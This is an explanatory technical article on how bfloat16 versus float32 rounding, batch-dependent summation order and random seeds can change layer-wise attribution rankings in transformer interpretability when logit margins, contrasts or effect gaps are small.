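# How numerical precision and random seeds affect layer-wise attributions when output margins are small

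## What does it mean to say that a layer is responsible for an output?

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Layer-wise attribution methods, which are used in this field, give each layer of a language model a score for how much it contributes to a chosen output. Researchers usually take the highest-scoring layer to be where the model does the relevant computation. The well-known claim that GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, recalls facts in its early-to-middle layers is based on such scores.

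Suppose a researcher wants to know which layer of a 24-layer model is responsible for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". She runs the analysis in float32, a 32-bit number format, and layer 14 scores highest at 0.34, ahead of layer 17 at 0.30. A colleague repeats the analysis in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, with the same weights, prompts and code. This time layer 17 scores highest at 0.43, and layer 14 scores 0.29. The model still answers "Paris" in both runs, but the two researchers will report different layers as responsible, and at least one of their results will reflect the arithmetic more than the model.

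This case is made up. The closest published one is in *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which studies an automated search for the connections inside a model that matter for a task. When the search was run on GPT-2 with all weights and activations cut from 32 bits to 8, it became significantly worse at picking out the right connections. The paper's explanation is that removing a single connection changes the numbers only slightly, and coarse rounding can erase that change. The result is suggestive, but it is about connections rather than layers, and 8 bits is much coarser than bfloat16.

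### The residual stream, the margin and the contrast

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The layers then update these vectors one after another. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it:

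$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector after layer $l$, $a_l$ is the output of the attention part and $m_l$ is the output of the MLP. The running sum is the **residual stream**, and layer $l$ adds $a_l + m_l$ to it. Because the stream is a sum, we can ask what one layer's term contributed. This is harder to answer than it looks from the equation, because later terms depend on earlier ones. Layer 17, for example, computes its term from a stream that already contains layer 14's, so changing layer 14's term also changes layer 17's.

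After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream at the final token position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one output vector for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a **logit** for each token, a raw score that the softmax then converts into a probability.

The **margin** is the difference between the logits of the two answers under comparison, on one input:

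$$y(x) = \text{logit}(\text{Paris} \mid x) - \text{logit}(\text{Rome} \mid x)$$

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, point out that the margin equals the log-odds of the first answer if the model may choose only between the two answers. A margin of 3 therefore means a probability of about 95% for Paris, a margin of 0.2 means about 55%, and a margin of zero means a tie. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the margin over the probability of the right answer, partly because using the probability can miss components that push against that answer.

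Most attribution methods need a second input. For example, Zhang and Nanda pair a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", with a corrupted one, "The Colosseum is in". The **contrast** is the margin on the clean prompt minus the margin on the corrupted prompt. The contrast can be small even when the margin on the clean prompt is large. A model that wrongly put the Colosseum in Paris too, for instance, could have a large margin on both prompts and almost no contrast.

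### Four ways to score a layer

**Ablation** needs only the clean prompt. The researcher replaces what layer 14 writes with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, runs the rest of the model, and records how far the margin falls. A large fall supports the claim that the model needs layer 14 to prefer Paris as strongly as it does.

That claim is broad, because the layer may have several functions at once. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note that the activations on a prompt like this also carry the information that the text is English and that it states a fact about a location. Zeroing the activations can damage any of this information. Ablation can also understate a layer's contribution, since later components sometimes compensate for part of what was removed. They cite a case in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the loss,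 which would leave only about 30% of the original contribution visible.

**Activation patching** replaces an activation with one from another run, and in its usual form it takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the margin.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but with one layer's activation swapped for the stored clean one.

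The normalised patching score states how much of the contrast the swap restores:

$$\text{score}(l) = \frac{y_{\text{patched}} - y_{\text{corrupted}}}{y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means that the swap changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that it restored the full clean margin. Scores usually fall between these values but can fall outside them. The score is undefined when the contrast is zero and means little when the contrast is tiny. For this reason, *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) drops every case with a contrast below 1, which removes 29% of the cases on one of its three tasks.

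The logits below would produce the made-up result above. The last column shows the differences after rounding each logit to the nearest 0.125. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) reports steps of that size in answer scores when a model outputs logits in bfloat16.

| Run | Paris | Rome | Margin | Margin after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20.60 | 20.00 | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| Corrupted | 19.80 | 20.00 | −0.20 | −0.250 |
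| Layer 14 patched | 20.05 | 19.98 | 0.07 | 0.000 |
| Layer 17 patched | 20.08 | 20.04 | 0.04 | 0.125 |

Without rounding, layer 14 scores 0.27/0.80 = 0.34 and layer 17 scores 0.24/0.80 = 0.30. With rounding, layer 14 scores 0.25/0.875 = 0.29 and layer 17 scores 0.375/0.875 = 0.43. The order reverses because rounding changes the numerators, which differ by only 0.03 beforehand. The division cannot reverse the order on a single prompt pair, because both layers have the same denominator.

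Strictly, a researcher can conclude from a high score only that layer 14's clean activation is enough to move the answer towards Paris in a run that is otherwise about the Colosseum. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish this from the opposite experiment, which puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean activation was necessary. The two experiments can give opposite results. If the answer depends on both layer 14 and layer 17, corrupting either one alone is enough to ruin it, but restoring either one alone has no effect.

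Patching also measures only the effect of what differs between the two prompts. A layer that makes a city name more likely to come next does so for both landmarks, so it will score near zero even if the output depends heavily on it.

The result also depends on which activation a researcher patches. They can patch only what layer 14 adds to the residual stream, or the whole stream at that depth, which includes everything earlier layers added. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda patches the whole stream in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, using the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and a corrupted version in which Mary gives the bag. In the early layers, patching works at the giver's name just before "gave", the only token that differs between the prompts. From around layers 7 and 8, it works at the final token instead. Nanda says this tracks where information about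 the giver travels, but leaves open what the model computes with it.

**Direct logit attribution** involves no intervention. It takes what layer $l$ writes at the final position, $v_l$, and projects it onto the difference between the two answers' output vectors:

$$s_l = \langle v_l,\; u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Rome}} \rangle$$

A large positive value means that the layer directly pushes the output towards Paris. The value excludes indirect effects, so if layer 14 matters only because layer 17 uses layer 14's output, layer 14 can score zero here and still score highly under patching.

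*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) gives an example of the kind of claim the method supports. In 50 small transformers trained to predict a property of elliptic curves, the layer 1 MLP had a mean absolute contribution 3.2 times that of the layer 0 MLP. Li and colleagues compared such values with the effects of interventions on 500 sampled sets of attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention part) under each of four prompt orderings. The correlation ranged from 0.84 to 0.92 for ablation and from 0.76 to 0.88 for patching. These correlations are high enough to use the values for a shortlist, but the researchers do not treat them as a guarantee of the right ranking.

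**Attribution patching** is a cheap estimate of activation patching. Instead of making the swap, the researcher computes the gradient of the margin with respect to the layer's activation $a$ on the corrupted prompt, which gives the rate at which the margin would respond to a very small change in each number, and multiplies it by the change that the swap would have made:

$$\hat{\Delta}_l = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla_a\, y_{\text{corrupted}}$$

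Computing the estimate for every layer takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total, whereas activation patching needs a new forward pass for each swap. This reduces compute only modestly for 24 layers, but Nanda estimates a reduction of about 30,000-fold when patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

Attribution patching supports a weaker claim than patching does, because it gives what patching would find if the margin changed linearly between the corrupted activation and the clean one. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error from this linear assumption into a dominant quadratic term and a smaller cubic remainder. Nanda found the estimate decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, but bad for large ones, such as the residual stream, which is a problem for ranking whole layers.

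So "responsible" has at least four meanings here, and the methods can identify different layers even with perfect arithmetic. Changing the details of a single method can also change which layers it identifies. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts in GPT-2 XL by adding random noise to the landmark's name, patching blocks of five adjacent MLPs gave a clear peak around layer 16. When they swapped in another landmark instead, that peak no longer stood out. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026), patching identified layers 1 to 8 of Phi-3.5 and, most strongly, layer 1 of Llama-3-8B, although the signal that the model was going to fail formed late in the network.

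These disagreements are not mistakes, because the questions differ. A disagreement between float32 and bfloat16 is harder to justify, because both runs use the same weights, prompts and formula, and a researcher who reports "layer 14" does not normally intend the claim to apply only to float32.

### What a probe claims

A **probe** is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's hidden states, the vectors in the residual stream. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses the standard method, which trains a separate logistic regression for each layer and leaves the model unchanged. In the landmark example, a researcher would collect many prompts about French and Italian landmarks, store the hidden states after layer 14, and train the classifier to tell the two countries apart. High accuracy on new prompts would show that the country is readable at layer 14.

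A probe's accuracy in recovering a fact from a layer does not show that the model uses the fact there. Jiang illustrates this with a hidden state that holds the same fact in each of two coordinates. The probe may read the first coordinate while the rest of the model reads only the second. The probe would then be perfectly accurate, but deleting what it reads would not change the model's answer.

Layers add to the residual stream, so information written by an early layer can be readable many layers before it is used, and many layers after. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), probes decoded a conversation partner's level of expertise best at layer 8, but interventions there had no effect on the output. Interventions began to affect the output only around layer 36. A probe and a patching sweep can therefore identify different layers without contradicting each other.

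### Number formats and seeds

**Bfloat16** (bf16) stores a number in 16 bits: one for the sign, 8 for the exponent, which sets the scale, and 7 for the fraction, which sets the detail within that scale. Seven fraction bits give 128 values between 1 and 2 and another 128 between 2 and 4, so the gaps widen as the numbers grow. Between 256 and 512 the gap is 2, so adding 0.5 to 256 gives 256. Adding 0.5 four times, with rounding after each step, still gives 256, but summing the four halves first and adding the result to 256 gives 258. The order of a sum can therefore change its result, and a small term can be lost when added to a large one. Both can happen in a residual stream, which is a long sum of terms of very different sizes.

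**Float32** (fp32) has 8 exponent bits, like bf16, and so nearly the same range, but its 23 fraction bits give it more than eight million values between 1 and 2. It also rounds, but in relative steps of about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with $7.8 \times 10^{-3}$ for bf16. Every bf16 number is also an fp32 number, so a researcher can convert bf16 weights to fp32 without loss and run the same model in both formats, as Lee (2026) does in *More Bits Won't Fix It*.

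A **random seed** is the number that starts a pseudo-random number generator. The generator is deterministic, so a researcher who records the seed can reproduce the same sequence. Seeds can affect an attribution study at several points, including the model's initial weights and the choice of prompts. Changing the seed draws a new sample, so results can differ even when the arithmetic is exact, whereas switching numerical formats changes the approximation of a single quantity. If layer 14 leads on one sample of prompts and layer 17 on another, using more prompts might resolve the disagreement, but running both samples in fp32 will not.

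## How large is the rounding error in a model's logits?

When a computer stores a number in a floating-point format, it replaces the number with the nearest value that the format can represent. The rounding error is therefore at most half the gap between neighbouring values. For numbers between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$, the gaps are

$$\text{step}_{\text{bf16}} = 2^{e-7}, \qquad \text{step}_{\text{fp32}} = 2^{e-23}$$

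because bf16 has 7 fraction bits and fp32 has 23.

| Size of the logit | bf16 step | fp32 step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.0078 | 0.00000012 |
| 16 to 32 | 0.125 | 0.0000019 |
| 32 to 64 | 0.25 | 0.0000038 |
| 256 to 512 | 2 | 0.000031 |
| 1024 to 2048 | 8 | 0.00012 |

For numbers of any given size, the fp32 step is 65,536 times smaller than the bf16 step. Float16 (fp16), another 16-bit format, has 10 fraction bits, so its steps are eight times smaller than those of bf16, but it covers a much narrower range of numbers.

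Rounding can move each of the two logits in a margin by up to half the gap between adjacent representable values, so it can change the margin by up to the full gap. For example, two logits near 20 that differ by 0.10 will differ by either 0.125 or 0 after rounding to bf16, depending on where they fall between representable values. This happens even if every earlier calculation in the model was exact.

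### A model with very large logits

Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the softmax probabilities nor the margin, so the usual training loss does not keep this shared offset small. The offset would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but in bf16 a large offset can ruin the output because the step size grows with the magnitude of the whole logit, including the offset.

Salishev, Volkovich and Granichin (2026), in *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks*, found such a case in Pythia-70M, a small language model from EleutherAI. They measured its loss, the average negative log-probability it gives to the correct next token, on about 253,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The loss was 4.55 nats in fp32 and 6.68 nats in bf16, which is like the probability of the correct token falling from about 1 in 95 to about 1 in 800.

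The median logit was 1061, while the top two logits differed by a median of only 0.73. Near 1061, bf16 can represent only multiples of 8, such as 1056, 1064 and 1072. Logits of 1061.00 and 1061.73 therefore both become 1064, as does everything else between 1060 and 1068, and this rounding erases the model's ranking of its leading tokens. In fp32, the same difference of 0.73 spans about 6,000 representable values.

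Salishev and colleagues also tried bf16 weights with fp32 arithmetic, and the loss was 4.56. Rounding the weights therefore raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and computing in bf16 added the other 2.12. They attribute 1.7 nats of the increase to the output projection, which multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, and 0.4 to attention.

The difference probably arises because each logit is a sum over many weights, whose rounding errors partly cancel. If the computer rounds the logit after the sum, no later step can cancel that error. Rounding the weights also happens only once, producing a slightly different model that a researcher can then study as precisely as they like.

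"We ran the model in bf16" can describe two different experiments. If only the weights are in bf16, the logits may be almost as accurate as in fp32. If the output projection is in bf16 too, converting the logits to fp32 afterwards does not help, because the conversion keeps the rounded values.

One way to avoid this is to subtract one answer's output vector from the other's and then project the final vector onto the difference, all in fp32. This gives the margin without producing a number near 1061. Direct logit attribution applies the same operation to each layer. The operation cannot remove the error that attention introduces, because that error is already in the final vector.

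Pythia-70M is an extreme case. In the same paper, the image classifier DeiT-Tiny had an accuracy of 91.36% in bf16 and 91.33% in fp32 on a set of pet photographs. The Pythia-70M result repeated exactly from run to run, so running the bf16 model twice would not have revealed a problem.

### Why the order of a sum matters

The last rounding step is only one source of error. Almost every number inside a transformer is a sum of hundreds or thousands of products, and the result can depend on the order of the additions, as it did in the earlier sum of 256 and four halves.

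Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in which the order of addition changes the result in bf16 but not in fp32. The sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 comes to 1.0078 in bf16 if we add the two small numbers first, and to 1.0 if we add them to 1.0 one at a time. Adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in two different orders, however, gives results that differ in the last bits in both formats.

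A graphics processing unit (GPU) splits a matrix multiplication into tiles, computes partial sums for many tiles at once and then combines them. The program that does this for one operation is called a kernel, and its tile size often depends on the shape of the matrices, which in turn depends on the number of prompts in the batch. Changing the batch size can therefore change the tiles, which changes the order of addition, the rounding and finally the logits. Splitting a model over four GPUs instead of two also regroups the sums, and another type of GPU may use other kernels or arithmetic instructions.

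Fixing the random seed does not prevent this, because an ordinary forward pass draws no random numbers. Yuan and colleagues add that results can still vary in practice when PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, is set to use deterministic algorithms.

Special kernels can remove some of the variation. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), He and the company Thinking Machines Lab built bf16 kernels whose results do not depend on batch size, though they make matrix multiplication about 20% slower and their results still depend on the type of GPU. The paper's own system, ReproFuse, also keeps results the same across different GPU types by using only multiply-add instructions that follow the IEEE standard for floating-point arithmetic.

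Fixing the order of a bf16 sum makes the rounding error the same on every run but does not make it smaller, so reproducible logits can still be inaccurate.

Batch dependence is easy to introduce by accident in a patching study. A researcher might compute the clean and corrupted margins one prompt at a time, then run the patched prompts in large batches to save time. The margins in the patching score would then be computed with different orders of addition, and part of the apparent layer effect would be due to batch size.

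### How much the logits differ between runs

Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, measured several of these effects separately. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, on 500 TruthfulQA questions and recorded all the logits for the first token of each answer. They used the same weights in nine configurations, which differed in number format, batch size, attention kernel and inference engine (the software that runs the model).

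Attention computes a table of scores between token positions, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to average another set of vectors. An unfused implementation does these steps separately and rounds the scores and weights to the working precision. A fused implementation does them in one kernel and keeps the intermediate values in fp32. Both would give the same result in exact arithmetic.

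| What changed | Largest logit change, mean over prompts | Prompts with a new top token |
|---|---|---|
| Unfused to fused attention, in fp32 | 0.00006 | 0% |
| fp32 to fp16 | 0.033 | 0.6% |
| fp32 to bf16 | 0.257 | 1.8% |
| Hugging Face to vLLM engine, in bf16 | 0.277 | 1.0% |
| Batch of 1 to batch of 50, in bf16 | 0.278 | 1.0% |
| Unfused to fused attention, in bf16 | 2.08 | 8.0% |

Switching between fused and unfused attention kernels barely changed the logits in fp32, but in bf16 it changed them about eight times as much as going from fp32 to bf16 with fused attention did. This is a problem for interpretability researchers who want to read or edit attention weights. They generally need the unfused kernel, which is less accurate in bf16, because a fused kernel never stores the full table of weights.

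Changing the batch size in bf16 moves the logits as much as changing the number format because it can change the order in which values are summed. The rounding error in a bf16 run depends on that order, so two bf16 runs can easily differ from each other as much as either differs from the fp32 result.

The middle column gives the largest change among 152,064 logits, so it overstates the change in a typical one. Wu and Xu also report the Euclidean distance between the full sets of logits. Dividing it by the square root of the vocabulary size gives a typical change per logit of about 0.045 between fp32 and bf16, and about 0.35 between unfused and fused attention in bf16. For comparison, the patched margins for layers 14 and 17 in the made-up Eiffel Tower example differed by 0.03. That is close enough to 0.045 to be worrying, although the two numbers are not strictly comparable, because some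 of the 0.045 may be a shift that all logits share, which would cancel in a margin.

Changes of this size left the top token the same on most prompts. The median gap between the top two logits was 2.31 in fp32, and only 39 of the 500 prompts had a gap below 0.25. With fused attention, every change of top token under fp16 or bf16 occurred on one of those 39 prompts. The bf16 run in the Hugging Face library changed the top token on nine of them and on none of the other 461. Unfused attention in bf16 was again worse, changing the top token on 2.7% of the prompts with a gap of 1 or more.

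Wu and Xu prove a condition that accounts for this pattern. The top token cannot change between two runs if the difference between the largest and smallest logit changes is less than the gap between the top two logits. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so many prompts that fail it will still keep their top token.

When Wu and Xu reran 25 prompts, all nine configurations reproduced their own logits exactly. As with Pythia-70M, the errors were stable within a configuration and became visible only when the configuration changed. These results cover one model on one type of GPU with short prompts, and longer prompts or other models could behave differently.

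### What happens over a long answer

Yuan and colleagues studied whole answers rather than single tokens. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The models used greedy decoding, which always outputs the token with the highest logit, so sampling could not cause differences between answers.

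The effect was largest for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes long chains of reasoning, on the mathematics benchmark AIME'24. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 configurations was 9.15 percentage points in bf16, 5.74 in fp16 and zero in fp32. In bf16, the length of its answers to the same question had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

The 9-point standard deviation on AIME'24 amounts to fewer than three problems, because the benchmark has 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.04 points in bf16, 1.12 in fp16 and 0.12 in fp32. Over 90% of the bf16 answers on MATH500 diverged at some point between configurations, but many of the errors cancelled out in the average. In fp32, 2.2% of the answers diverged.

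In one of the paper's examples, two bf16 answers to the same question split at a token where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The other run gave both about 46.65%, with "have" very slightly ahead. The log-odds margin between the two words was therefore 0.125 in the first run and practically zero in the second. A difference of 0.125 is exactly one bf16 step for logits between 16 and 32, so the answers probably split because of the smallest change bf16 could express at that size.

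After such a split, the model conditions on different text in each run, and the answers can drift arbitrarily far apart. Attribution studies usually look at the logits for one token after a fixed prompt, so differences don't compound in this way. The benchmark results are good evidence that bf16 margins move between configurations, but they provide little evidence of how far a single margin moves.

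For the DeepSeek model, token probabilities tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, more with small batches than with large ones, and slightly more on NVIDIA's A100 than on its L40S. Yuan and colleagues suggest reasons for each pattern, for example that the order of addition varies more with more GPUs, but they did not test these reasons separately.

Their proposed remedy, LayerCast, stores the weights in bf16 and converts each to fp32 just before using it. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of the MATH500 answers diverged, close to the figure for full fp32, and memory use was 34% lower than with full fp32. This fits the Pythia-70M result, where bf16 weights did little harm as long as the arithmetic was in fp32. LayerCast still has the slower arithmetic of fp32, but that is usually acceptable for an attribution study on a few hundred short prompts.

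### How errors grow or fade between layers

A rounding error in an early layer has to pass through all the later layers before it reaches the logits, and it can grow or disappear on the way. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied this by nudging the input embedding, the vectors that enter the first layer, and measuring how far the final hidden state moved:

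$$D(\epsilon, v) = \frac{\lVert f(x + \epsilon v) - f(x) \rVert}{\epsilon}$$

Here $x$ is the embedding, $v$ is a unit vector giving the direction of the nudge, $\epsilon$ is the size of the nudge, and $f$ gives the hidden state just before the unembedding. $D$ is the factor by which the model amplifies the nudge. In exact arithmetic, $D$ would approach a fixed value for each direction as $\epsilon$ shrinks. For the prompt "The capital of France is" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these values ranged from about 615 in the most sensitive direction to almost zero in the least sensitive.

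With fp32 arithmetic, the result depended on the size of the nudge:

- **Constant regime.** The smallest nudges disappeared in rounding, and the final hidden state was identical down to the last bit. The largest nudge that had no effect averaged about $9 \times 10^{-11}$, and it varied only about threefold across 4,096 directions.
- **Chaotic regime.** Nudges just large enough to survive the first roundings set off further rounding differences in later layers. At $\epsilon = 10^{-10}$, the difference grew to a similar extent in every direction, including those that should have had almost no effect.
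- **Signal-dominated regime.** With a nudge of 0.1, the growth from layer to layer broadly followed the model's true sensitivity, and rounding no longer determined the result.

Between the constant and chaotic regimes, the output moved in jumps. When Islam and colleagues increased the nudge in tiny steps, most steps left the output unchanged, so the median amplification was zero. A few steps changed it abruptly, which raised the mean amplification for Llama into the millions.

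A change as small as $10^{-10}$ remains small even when amplified millions of times. Over the whole sweep, Llama's final hidden state moved by at most 0.0001 on one set of prompts and 0.015 on the other. Such changes matter mainly when two tokens are nearly tied. When the researchers constructed a near-tie and applied a grid of perturbations no larger than $10^{-8}$, the higher-scoring token differed between neighbouring grid points about 16% of the time.

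Changing the number format moved the boundaries between the regimes but did not remove them. The transitions happened at larger nudges in bf16 and at much smaller ones in 64-bit arithmetic. For an embedding value of 0.01, the spacing formula gives a step of about $9 \times 10^{-10}$ in fp32 and $6 \times 10^{-5}$ in bf16, so a change large enough to alter the fp32 value can be rounded away in bf16.

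Averaging can recover some of the accuracy lost to rounding. A single fp32 estimate of the amplification in one direction was above 900, although the true maximum was 615. When Islam and colleagues averaged 100 forward passes with tiny random input changes, the estimate settled near 600. At least part of the rounding error therefore behaves like random noise.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to activation patching. Swapping in an activation from a prompt about a different landmark is a large change, so it should usually fall in the signal-dominated regime. But each layer also adds its own rounding error. In bf16, a single rounding can change a value by up to 0.4%, and the accumulated noise in hidden states is about 1%, far larger than the input changes that caused chaotic growth in fp32. Islam and colleagues also changed only the input, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether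 an error that enters at layer 14 has a larger effect than one that enters at layer 17.

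## When is a margin too small to rank layers?

When the margin is small, rounding can swap the top two tokens and change the model's answer, as both *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* and *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) note. The order of the layers depends instead on the gap between their effects. Either the margin or this gap can be small while the other is large.

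The contrast can be small too, with a different consequence again. These invented cases show each kind of smallness on its own:

| Case | Clean margin | Contrast | Effects of layers 10 and 14 | What a small error can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small margin | 0.05 | 4.0 | 2.0 and 1.0 | The model's answer |
| Small contrast | 6.0 | 0.05 | 0.8 and −0.4 | The normalised scores, here 16 and −8 |
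| Small gap | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.02 and 1.00 | The order of the layers |

In the middle case, each effect is much larger than the whole contrast. This can happen when layers carry differences that push in opposite directions and nearly cancel at the output. Layer 10 still clearly outranks layer 14, but a score of 16 is hard to interpret, and a slightly different contrast would have made it 8 or 30.

Researchers cannot tell from the size of the output margin alone whether a layer ranking is reliable.

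### How wide the gap must be

Let $e_{10}$ and $e_{14}$ be the effects of two layers in exact arithmetic, and let $\hat e_{10}$ and $\hat e_{14}$ be the measured values. Suppose that no measured effect is off by more than $\varepsilon$. If layer 14's true effect is larger by more than $2\varepsilon$, then

$$\hat e_{14} \;\ge\; e_{14} - \varepsilon \;>\; e_{10} + \varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat e_{10}$$

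and the measured order is correct. The worst that can happen is that the larger effect comes out $\varepsilon$ too low and the smaller one $\varepsilon$ too high, and a gap of more than $2\varepsilon$ survives even that. The argument also runs in the other direction, which is the useful one in practice because researchers see only measured values: if the measured gap exceeds $2\varepsilon$, the true order is the same as the measured order.

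The rule extends to a shortlist. *PAGR* (2026), a paper on choosing which database entries to give a language model, proves that the top $k$ items stay the same if the gap between the scores at ranks $k$ and $k+1$ exceeds twice the largest change in any score. Their order may still change.

*PAGR* adds a warning that also applies to layers. Its $\varepsilon$ is the distance between two sets of scores, so its theorem guarantees only that the sets agree, and two sets with the same bias agree perfectly even though both are wrong. If a researcher takes $\varepsilon$ from the difference between two bf16 runs, a gap above $2\varepsilon$ shows that those runs should give the same order. Showing that exact arithmetic would also give that order requires a bound on the distance from the exact values.

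We can work out such a bound for the last rounding step alone. Rounding two logits between 16 and 32 to bf16 can move a margin by up to 0.125. A layer effect is the difference between a patched margin and an unpatched one, so it can be off by up to 0.25, and the rule requires a gap of more than 0.5.

That is stricter than necessary. Both layers' effects subtract the same unpatched margin, so any error in it drops out when we compare them:

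$$\hat e_{14} - \hat e_{10} = \hat y_{14} - \hat y_{10}$$

Here $\hat y_{14}$ and $\hat y_{10}$ are the two patched margins. Each can be off by 0.125, so a gap of more than 0.25 is enough to rank the two layers. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) makes a similar point about SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features. Comparing two features by their separate error intervals can mislead, because the extremes of the two intervals may require conditions that cannot hold at the same time. The paper recommends comparing the features under the same conditions.

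When only some of the differences between layers are large enough to trust, a researcher can report a partial order. Suppose that layers 14, 17 and 10 have measured effects of 1.90, 1.80 and 0.70, and that two layers can be ranked only if their effects differ by more than 0.25. The researcher cannot rank layers 14 and 17 against each other, but she can rank both above layer 10. Many claims about where a computation happens require only a partial order like this one.

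The threshold of 0.25 covers only the rounding of the final logits. Earlier layers add further errors, and the number format does not determine their size. The rule is also sufficient but not necessary, so values 0.1 apart in bf16 may well be in the right order, though the bound does not guarantee it.

### A reversal caused by the final rounding

On an invented prompt, answer A has a logit of 18.30 and answer B has 18.12. Patching layer 10 raises A by 0.02, and patching layer 14 lowers B by 0.05. Every calculation is exact until the program stores the final logits in bf16, where values near 18 are spaced 0.125 apart (18, 18.125, 18.25 and so on).

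| Run | A | B | Margin | A in bf16 | B in bf16 | Margin in bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 18.30 | 18.12 | 0.18 | 18.250 | 18.125 | 0.125 |
| Layer 10 patched | 18.32 | 18.12 | 0.20 | 18.375 | 18.125 | 0.250 |
| Layer 14 patched | 18.30 | 18.07 | 0.23 | 18.250 | 18.125 | 0.125 |

The true effects are 0.02 for layer 10 and 0.05 for layer 14, but rounding changes them to 0.125 and 0, which reverses the ranking. Layer 10's small effect happens to move A across 18.3125, the midpoint between 18.25 and 18.375, so A rounds to a different value. Layer 14's larger effect leaves B just above 18.0625, so B still rounds to 18.125. The model picks answer A in all three runs, so checking its answers would not reveal the reversal.

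The reversal is possible only because the two layers act on different logits. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so if both patches had only raised A, the final rounding could have tied the layers but not reversed their ranking.

Suppose the two layers have the same true effects on many prompts, and that the logits of A and B are spread evenly and independently between the representable values. Layer 10's effect then moves A's logit across a rounding boundary on 0.02/0.125 = 16% of prompts, and layer 14's effect moves B's logit across one on 40%. The measured order of the layers is correct on about 34% of prompts, reversed on 10% and tied on 57%.

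Because of those ties, a script that sorts the layers and returns the first of any tied pair would name layer 10 as the stronger layer on about 66% of prompts, although layer 14 is stronger on all of them. Such tie-breaking rules are common. Li and colleagues, for example, resolve exact ties by a head's coordinates. The choice of rule rarely matters with fp32 scores, but bf16 logits can produce exact ties often.

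The average effects are much more reliable. Layer 10's measured effect is 0.125 on 16% of prompts and zero on the rest, which averages to 0.02, and layer 14's effects average to 0.05 in the same way. Under these assumptions, the average gap between the layers would be two standard errors above zero with about 26 different prompts. A researcher should therefore average the effects before ranking the layers, rather than rank the layers on each prompt and count how often each one comes first.

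Keeping the final logits in fp32 from the start removes this error, and the example then gives the correct values, 0.02 and 0.05. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) calls the general problem a rounding-location mismatch, in which two programs apply the same pair of operations, but one rounds the intermediate value to bf16 and the other keeps it in fp32. A transformer has many places where this can happen, and an fp32 output projection fixes only the last one.

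### Dividing by the contrast

Dividing the layers' scores by the same positive contrast doesn't change the layers' order within a prompt, as in the Eiffel Tower example. Dividing by a small contrast widens the gaps between the scores and enlarges their errors by the same factor.

A negative contrast reverses the ranking of the layers. Rounding alone can make the contrast negative when its true value is close to zero. Suppose the clean logits are 20.05 and 20.00 and the corrupted ones are 20.07 and 20.06. The true contrast is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. In bf16, the clean logits both become 20.0, while the corrupted ones become 20.125 and 20.0, so the contrast becomes −0.125. The layer with the largest effect would then get the lowest score, even if every effect were exact.

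*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) studies how a non-transformer language model completes sentences with the right name. It divides by the absolute value of the contrast. The stated reason is that on prompts where the model prefers the wrong name, maximising the usual score would make the model more wrong. Dividing by the absolute value also avoids the sign problem, so the scores on any one prompt always keep the order of the raw effects.

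The same code replaces a contrast of exactly zero with 1 to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the score jump. An effect of 0.125 scores 1 if the contrast is 0.125 but only 0.125 if the contrast is zero, and these two contrasts can be neighbouring values in bf16.

The claim about a shared denominator holds for the plain score, which rises steadily with the effect. Li and colleagues use scores that also penalise overshooting, so that a set of attention heads does best when its effect $u$ equals the contrast $\Delta$:

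$$g_\Delta(u) = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - u|}{|\Delta|}$$

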